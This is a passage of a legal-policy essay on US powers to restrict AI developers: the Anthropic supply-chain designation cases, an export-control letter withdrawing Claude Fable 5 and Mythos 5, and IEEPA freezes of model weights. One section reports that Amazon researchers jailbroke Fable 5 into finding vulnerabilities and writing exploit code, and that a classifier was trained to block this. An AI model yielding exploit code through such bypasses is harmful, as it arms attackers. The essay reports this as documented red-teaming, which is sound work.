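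Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The ban came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael, in the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, because nothing showed that the matter was too urgent to allow them.

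She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. Under its own regulations, the under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did so instead. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no discussion of any, including the option of not buying Claude.

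The technical case against Anthropic had weakened by then. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

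Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest part to strike down. Amazon and Google are military contractors that also provide Anthropic's cloud computing, so the order, read literally, would have cut the company off from the computers it needs to operate. Section 3252 covers subcontracts on sensitive systems, not contractors' private dealings. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the order.

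Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. She also stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. Anthropic had offered evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

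On September 25 the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic was "manipulating" Claude's design and operation when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority did not think that "manipulate" implies a bad motive, even though it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. Anthropic's openness about its restrictions was therefore no defense.

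The majority also viewed the evidence differently. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

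The two courts' constitutional rulings are hard to reconcile. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the government acted, while the majority in Washington accepted prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, whereas the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

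The majority's reading of "manipulate" is very broad. Every developer trains its models to do some things and not others, so almost any AI supplier could meet the definition once the department decides it needs something the model refuses to do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in dissent, writing that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", and that Congress had in mind dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

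On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the petition by then.

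In the meantime, each side has a ruling in its favor. The designation under section 3252 is void, and Lin has permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures she found unlawful. The designation under section 4713 remains in force, so the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for the department. That restriction is much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced, because contractors may still use Claude in their other business.

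### What the threat accomplished

The DPA threat could be useful to Hegseth even without a winning legal argument. Baker had observed that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation just because a power is available. That works partly because refusing a DPA order can be a crime, so a company that thinks an order is unlawful takes a serious risk if it refuses to comply before a court agrees. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Even if Anthropic won, the government might have had the use of the model in the meantime.

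A threat also requires less of the government than an order does. Hegseth did not have to decide which of the three demands he was making, find that it promoted national defense, or persuade Commerce to override its own rules. Anthropic had to plan for all three demands but had no order it could ask a court to set aside.

Anthropic still did not give in, possibly because the threat was not very credible. Hegseth had told the company in the same meeting that he had many other suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with its product being so essential that the government must compel its supply. His two threats also conflicted, since using the DPA would have brought Anthropic further into the military's systems, while the designation would have removed it from them.

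Lin treated the DPA threat as evidence that Hegseth did not really believe Anthropic was dangerous. So did Endrias and Rozenshtein in early March, when they predicted that the designation would fail in court. The threat and the designation conflict less if the government's real complaint was the restrictions, as the D.C. Circuit majority believed. An official could consistently want Claude without restrictions but prefer no Claude to a restricted one. It is much harder to explain why he would want to compel supply from a company he suspected of planning sabotage.

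On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government would plausibly have made a quiet deal once it had punished the company in public.

There is no way to tell how much the DPA threat influenced other developers, though they could see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal. Several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline. OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after the ban. It claimed three restrictions of its own, two of them very close to Anthropic's, but Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might amount to little more than "all lawful use".

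Because Hegseth never issued a DPA order, neither court had to decide whether Title I can force a developer to drop its restrictions or retrain a model. Another official could make the same threat, and its legality would be just as uncertain unless Congress adopts one of the pending proposals to narrow Title I. For now the designation is the more credible threat, because a federal appeals court has upheld it. But it works only on a company that wants to sell to the military or its contractors, so it would not work on an insider who is keeping a model secret and has no such sales to lose.

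## The 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Export controls apply to a company whether or not it sells to the military. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic, and within hours the company withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. The department imposed the restrictions by private letter, without a declared emergency or a new regulation, and lifted them 18 days later.

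### From launch to return

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Government testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

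Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

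The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

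The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to have the order set aside.

Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick waived the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

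### The terms of restoration

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests to Fable 5 and blocks some of them. Anthropic says it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users too.

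Lutnick's June 26 letter mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. When the controls ended, the company announced four commitments, some of which extended work it was already doing:

- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
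- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Even with the controls lifted, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

### What officials said they feared

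In his June 12 letter, Lutnick said there was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but he did not explain why. An official told Axios the same day that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks gave a third account. He said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

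The order fits the first of these reasons much better than the others. A jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the order did not bar Americans from using Fable 5. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but the government could check them because the other models were already available.

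*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguished two standards for controlling a model. The first is based on what the model adds to the tools an adversary already has, and the second only on whether it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's results, if correct, largely defeat the case for the order under the first standard but are irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thought there was a serious argument for the second standard, because a government can't take a capability back once it has spread.

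But the second standard would also cover nearly every leading model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Singling out Fable 5 is hard to justify under either standard unless officials had undisclosed evidence about the model. It also fed suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic again after their February dispute over military use, especially since Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

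### Questions from Congress and a suit that ended early

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, printed in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for his legal authorities, the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, and the names of the agencies or contractors who had evaluated the model. They also asked whether other public models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

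At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

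Legion, the company that sued, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. It told the federal court in Washington that it had lost Fable 5 "instantaneously" and could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors. It argued, among other claims, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, and asked the court to set it aside. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Anthropic did not join the suit. Anthropic was negotiating with Commerce at the time and said it was grateful to the administration.

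*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims soon after the controls ended. *Legion Legaltech v. United States* therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, had asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, and the suit did not resolve that question.

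### The is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Commerce normally adds a control by writing a new regulation and inviting public comment. It can act faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for a given export. The letter takes effect immediately.

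Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly before 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. They usually concerned sales to particular foreign parties, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. The provision fits poorly with an order that also covered a Canadian programmer in Canada. The government could reply that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Canada, and that Anthropic could not verify its users' identities. That argument would explain some controls outside the listed countries, but it would nearly remove the country limit from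 the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the risk had some factual basis but found no precedent for using this provision worldwide.

The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it focuses on the technology rather than the user. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

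This second ground has a procedural problem. The House members pointed out that the same section requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had done either. Kessler said in July that is-informed letters, unlike license decisions, don't need sign-off from other departments. That may be true of the letters in general, but it does not explain how Fable 5 became an identified emerging technology.

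### Exports that never leave the country

Because an ordinary export sends something abroad, Commerce also needed the deemed export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. For example, a San Francisco engineering firm that gives controlled blueprints to a French employee on a work visa has exported them to France. The rule does not apply to employees who are US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

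Suppose a Canadian lawyer on a temporary visa in Chicago asks Fable 5 to check a contract. Computers in a data center run the model on her prompt and send back text, while the model's weights stay in the data center. Under the deemed-export rule, Anthropic needs a license for this only if Fable 5 is controlled technology and the exchange releases that technology to her.

The first condition is doubtful. The statute defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick did not say which item he meant. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

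### Does answering a prompt release a model?

The second condition was the main legal dispute. The lawyer in Chicago never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A user who gets an edited contract back from Fable 5 learns almost nothing about how to build the model.

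Commerce had also taken the opposite position on cloud computing. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote access to items under its rules. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the order took the bill as a sign that the bureau did not yet have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about an existing power.

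The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers the release of source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. Fable's users received even less, since they did not get a program they could run themselves.

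The government's first good reply is that a model can be copied through distillation, in which someone sends it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is imperfect but can acquire much of the original's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. Some reporting suggested that officials also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos, though Hoefer cautioned that this came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company.

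Distillation can transfer a model's capability through its answers alone, but it takes a very large number of questions. That risk would support limits on bulk use, or on customers who appear to be harvesting answers, much better than a ban that stops a lawyer from using the model on one contract. The exclusion of object code is a problem for the government's argument here too, because the regulations already tolerate some risk that a determined recipient will reconstruct what the seller kept back.

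The second reply avoids the question of whether a prompt releases the model. Rozenshtein suggested that the model's answers could be controlled technology. If a foreign user asks for working attack code and gets it, the answer may be information necessary to develop or use an item the regulations cover, and Anthropic has plainly released it to the user. A separate Just Security analysis gave the example of someone in a restricted country using an American model to write code for a missile guidance system, which they could do without the weights.

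This is the government's strongest argument, but it supports a different order from the one Lutnick wrote. He restricted the models without identifying any category of answers or any controlled item they might help someone build. Most answers, such as the edited contract, would not be controlled technology on any reading. The government would therefore have to defend the full ban as a precaution, by arguing that Fable's safeguards could not reliably hold back the dangerous answers. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless found the precautionary case persuasive, with officials stopping the possible export first and settling the technical facts later. That is a reasonable approach to an emergency, but an answer about a contract would still not be an export.

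Anthropic might also have claimed the exception in 15 C.F.R. 734.7 for software that is already widely available. This claim would have been hard to reconcile with its other arguments. If using Fable 5 does not release the model, then use by hundreds of millions of people does not publish it either. The claim would have been even weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

Commerce probably lacked the authority to bar every foreigner from asking Fable 5 anything. It would have had a much better case for an order limited to dangerous categories of output.

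### Employees with access to the weights

Anthropic's own staff are in a different position. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that a foreign researcher copying the weights or working on them directly is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein also considered weights the cleanest fit for export controls. If Commerce had limited its letter to the weights, it could have left customers out and avoided the argument about prompts, but it would still have had to show that the weights were controlled technology.

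Unlike the researcher, a foreign salesperson who uses Fable 5 through the same kind of interface as a customer receives only answers, so the objections about customers also apply to him. The June 12 letter treated both employees alike.

A control on weights could also have made the immediate problem worse, because some of the researchers needed to repair Fable's safeguards might have been foreign nationals. Lutnick partly addressed this on June 26 by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the Fable 5 restrictions, although the two share an underlying model, so it is unclear how the rules applied to foreign researchers who worked on the shared weights.

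### Stopping a model without taking it

Anthropic obeyed the letter before any court had considered whether it was lawful. The threat of criminal penalties and the hope of a quick settlement gave the company strong reasons to comply. An unpublished letter signed by one official was therefore enough to take offline a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The government did not acquire the model, and Anthropic could have kept using it internally with American staff. The most useful thing the government got was a promise of early access to future models, which came from the negotiations rather than the export rules. That access lets officials test a model but does not give them control of it.

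The episode also made the administration's voluntary review of new models harder to decline. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. His answer addressed restricting models that officials already know about, but not the undisclosed models that were part of Bera's question.

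An is-informed letter has to name an item and go to someone who might export it. If officials learned of a secret model, they could use such a letter to forbid its holder to send the weights abroad or give them to a foreign colleague. But an American insider who ran the model alone on a computer in the United States would not be exporting anything and could keep using it without a license.

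## Freezing property under IEEPA: TikTok, Tornado Cash and the tariff ruling

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who has declared the right kind of emergency can freeze property inside the United States and forbid its holder to sell, move or even use it. This power applies even if nothing is being exported, but only if a foreign party has an interest in the property.

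Presidents have mostly used IEEPA to impose sanctions on hostile governments, terrorists and drug traffickers. Since 2020 they have also tried to use it to restrict two phone apps, block Tornado Cash, a program that runs without an owner, and impose tariffs. Courts stopped them each time, though two of the rulings were only preliminary.

### From an emergency to a freeze

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires that the threat behind the emergency come at least substantially from abroad. A model that an American hides in Nevada appears to be a domestic problem, so the president would have to cite a foreign threat, such as the risk that Chinese intelligence will steal it. Courts rarely question such findings. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review an emergency declaration at all, and the Supreme Court decided the case without resolving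 that question.

The president may use IEEPA powers only against the threat he named when declaring the emergency, but he can rely on an emergency that already exists. Trump's 2020 order against TikTok relied on one he had declared in 2019 over foreign communications technology. President Obama's 2015 order declaring an emergency over malicious cyber activity originally allowed sanctions on "any person" responsible. Trump limited those sanctions to foreign persons in June 2025, partly to prevent their misuse against domestic political opponents, but a later order could widen them again.

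Once there is an emergency, the president may regulate, block, compel or prohibit almost any dealing in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Dealing includes holding and using property, so an order could stop a company from running a model even if the model never leaves its data center. The order can bind individuals as well as companies.

In October 2001, Congress amended IEEPA to allow the government to block property during an investigation. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most American sanctions, can therefore freeze property before deciding whether its owner belongs on a sanctions list. The statute sets no deadline for the investigation.

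The power to demand information is wider than the power to freeze property. The president can make any person keep records, hand over papers and give complete information under oath about property in which a foreigner "has or has had any interest". If a foreign investor sold its stake last year, officials could still demand information about the property, though they could no longer freeze it on that ground. They can also demand any other information they need to enforce the act, which should help when they don't yet know whether a foreign interest exists.

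Willful violations of IEEPA carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. IEEPA also shields people who obey an order in good faith from liability. If OFAC told a cloud company to lock a developer's account, the company would have a strong reason to comply and little reason to fight the order.

### Why the government can't keep what it freezes

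IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, let the government take title to enemy property. Congress left that power out of IEEPA, which it passed in 1977 for peacetime emergencies. It treated confiscation, which is permanent, as a measure for war. A freeze can be undone when the emergency ends or the countries involved reach a deal.

Congress restored a narrow power to confiscate property in 2001. The president can use it only while the country is fighting an armed conflict, or after a foreign state or foreign citizens have attacked it. The property must also belong to a foreign person, organization or country that the president determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in 2003 to confiscate property of the Iraqi government, in an order printed in the notes to the U.S. Code.

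A president could claim to meet the first condition during any armed conflict, even one unrelated to AI. The second condition would still protect an American developer, because the clause doesn't cover American-owned property.

The president might try to get around this by ordering a company to transfer its model weights to a federal agency, since IEEPA also lets him "direct and compel" a transfer of property with a foreign interest. No court appears to have ruled on this reading, but it looks weak. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders by Presidents Carter and Reagan that required American banks to send frozen Iranian assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. But those assets belonged to Iran, and the government was mostly passing them on. If "compel" allowed the government to take American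 property for its own use, Congress would probably not have needed a separate confiscation clause with such strict conditions.

### A freeze may need a warrant

In February 2006 OFAC froze the funds of KindHearts, a Muslim charity in Toledo, Ohio, while it investigated suspected support for Hamas. Three and a half years later OFAC still had not made a final decision to put the charity on the sanctions list. In August 2009 a federal judge in Ohio, James Carr, ruled that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment and that OFAC should have shown a judge probable cause. He also found that OFAC had violated due process by not telling KindHearts enough about the accusations to let it answer them.

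The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached a similar result in 2011 in a case about the Oregon branch of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation. It upheld OFAC's decision to put the branch on the sanctions list but ruled that OFAC needed a warrant to freeze the assets of an organization inside the United States.

A federal court in Washington, D.C., had ruled the other way in 2005, holding that blocking an American charity's assets was not a seizure. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. The Ninth Circuit's ruling matters most for AI because it binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

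A warrant requirement would make it harder to freeze a model on a rumor, but it might not delay officials much if they had good evidence. The Fourth Amendment has an exception for urgent circumstances, and since someone can copy model weights quickly, the government could plausibly freeze the weights first and go to a judge straight afterwards.

### TikTok and WeChat

In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Beijing company that owned the video app TikTok, and on transactions involving the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Commerce then listed what American companies could no longer do for TikTok. They could not offer it in app stores after September 27, and from November 12 they could not host it, carry its traffic or use its code. (A separate order under foreign-investment law told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.)

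The administration feared that China could make ByteDance hand over data on TikTok's 100 million American users or censor what they saw. On September 27, 2020, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban in *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al*, hours before it was due to take effect. He relied on two exemptions in IEEPA, which bar the president from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "information or informational materials", such as films, photographs and news feeds.

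The government replied that it was only stopping deals between businesses. Nichols thought the word "indirectly" ruled out this defense, because the ban's whole purpose was to reduce the number of Americans using TikTok, eventually to zero. The government also argued that users' messages had value because they made the platform more valuable. He answered that, by this reasoning, a letter would lose its protection because it brings business to the mail carrier.

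The government's better argument was that Congress could not have meant to leave the president powerless if a foreign government came to dominate the country's data services. Nichols conceded there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute's text. He also found ample evidence that China posed a threat, but less substantial evidence that TikTok itself did.

Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania issued another injunction in October. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, describe her as protecting an area outside IEEPA's reach. In December Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions. According to *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*, he also said that Commerce had probably violated administrative law by failing to consider milder alternatives.

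A group of American WeChat users sued in San Francisco, and in September 2020 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the ban on the app because it raised serious questions under the First Amendment (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2020). Many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for WeChat, and the government had narrower options, such as keeping the app off official devices. The "serious questions" standard did not require Beeler to find the ban unconstitutional. In the TikTok case, Nichols did not decide the First Amendment issue.

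President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided the merits. The two exemptions remain in the statute. The WeChat ruling is now a weaker precedent because in 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the later law requiring TikTok's sale.

### Are model weights informational materials?

No court has answered this, and both sides have a serious case.

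A developer could argue that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers model weights, because weights are numbers in a file and the exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress also expressly listed CD-ROMs. In the TikTok litigation, Judge Nichols read the exemption broadly, as Congress had intended.

The government could reply that most of the listed items are things people read, look at or listen to, whereas weights are a tool. OFAC's Iran regulations deny the exemption to software that is subject to the export regulations, but judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so OFAC's view would have less influence in court than it once did. The exemption itself also excludes some exports that the government controls under other laws, but it refers to sections of an export statute that Congress mostly repealed in 2018. Lawyers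 could therefore dispute whether controls under the newer statute count.

The exemption may cover a model's weights but not access to the model as a service. OFAC limits it to material "fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". A finished file of weights meets that test, but an answer the model has not yet written does not. On OFAC's reading, the president would therefore have more freedom to cut off a foreign customer's access than to stop the export of the weights. That seems backwards if the concern is security, because the weights give their recipient far more than access does.

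IEEPA's exemption for imports and exports of information would often not protect a hidden model, because a freeze on weights that someone keeps and runs inside the United States need not restrict either. A hidden model also has no public users whose conversations a court would want to protect.

### Tornado Cash and property that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is software for mixing cryptocurrency. Many people pay into a common pool and withdraw the same amounts to new accounts, which hides who paid whom. Some users want privacy for lawful payments, but North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and OFAC put it on the sanctions list in 2022.

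The pools run on smart contracts, small programs stored on a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers maintain. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change at least twenty of these programs, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter those programs, remove them or stop anyone from using them.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, reasoned that IEEPA covers only property, that property means something a person can own, and that ownership includes some power to exclude others. The unchangeable programs failed that test. The Treasury also called them contracts, but a contract needs at least two parties, and a user of the software had no counterparty. The lower court had compared the programs to a vending machine, but Willett pointed out that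 a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

The decision is binding only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It doesn't protect software in general, because Willett distinguished these programs from ones that their developers could still change or disconnect. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

By this test, secret model weights are property, because the company decides who may use them and can delete them. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and OFAC's definition of property includes intangibles such as patents and copyrights. No court has applied IEEPA to weights, but this is the safest of the three answers.

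Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are harder to freeze. Like the developers of Tornado Cash, the developer can no longer withdraw what it released, although it may still own a copyright or enforce a license. But even a model that nobody controlled would have to run on computers that somebody owns, and OFAC could try to freeze those if a foreigner had an interest in them.

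### The tariff ruling and the three votes for major questions

IEEPA includes the power to "regulate" imports. In 2025 Trump relied on that word to impose tariffs on nearly every country, citing emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorize tariffs. Tariffs are taxes, the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and the government could not name another statute in which "regulate" includes a power to tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs.

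Three justices relied on the major questions doctrine: Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine in different ways, but that number doesn't show how many justices voted to apply it.

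The split matters because Roberts used the major questions doctrine to reject two exceptions that a president would want in an AI case. He wrote that the doctrine applies to emergency statutes, and that it applies to tariffs even though they affect foreign affairs. Those passages had only three votes, so they are not a holding of the Court. He also left open how the doctrine would apply to other powers over foreign affairs. Kavanaugh argued that courts should not use it in foreign affairs cases "as a thumb on the scale against the President", as quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*.

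The ruling does little to limit ordinary freezes, because the statute explicitly lists the power to "block" and presidents have used it for decades. The six justices in the majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". But a freeze on a model that Americans built, own and use at home would fit neither description well. Its developer could appeal to Kagan's group on the text, to Roberts's group on the doctrine, and to the dissenters on the ground that the case was not about foreign affairs.

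### Does a foreign shareholder create an interest?

If a foreign fund owns 8% of an American AI developer, the president can cite the fund as a foreign national with an interest in property. The dispute is over which property that interest covers.

| Foreign connection | What the president might freeze | Is the answer settled? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund owns 8% of the shares | The fund's shares and dividends | Yes |
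| The fund owns 8% of the shares | The developer's model weights | No |
| A foreign customer pays for access | The customer's contract, unless an exemption applies | Mostly |
| An insider has agreed to sell a copy abroad | The copy he agreed to sell | Probably, but no court has ruled on it |
| Every owner, customer and buyer is American | Nothing | Yes, by the wording of the act |

The government's argument for freezing the weights rests on the words "any interest", which OFAC reads as an interest of any nature, direct or indirect. In 2002 the Seventh Circuit let OFAC freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. The charity held legal title to its money, but the court gave more weight to who benefited from it. In the Tornado Cash case, the trial judge found that the organization behind the software had an interest in it because the organization profited from it. By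 that reasoning, a shareholder who profits from a model could also have an interest in it. The Fifth Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision, but Judge Willett declined to define "interest".

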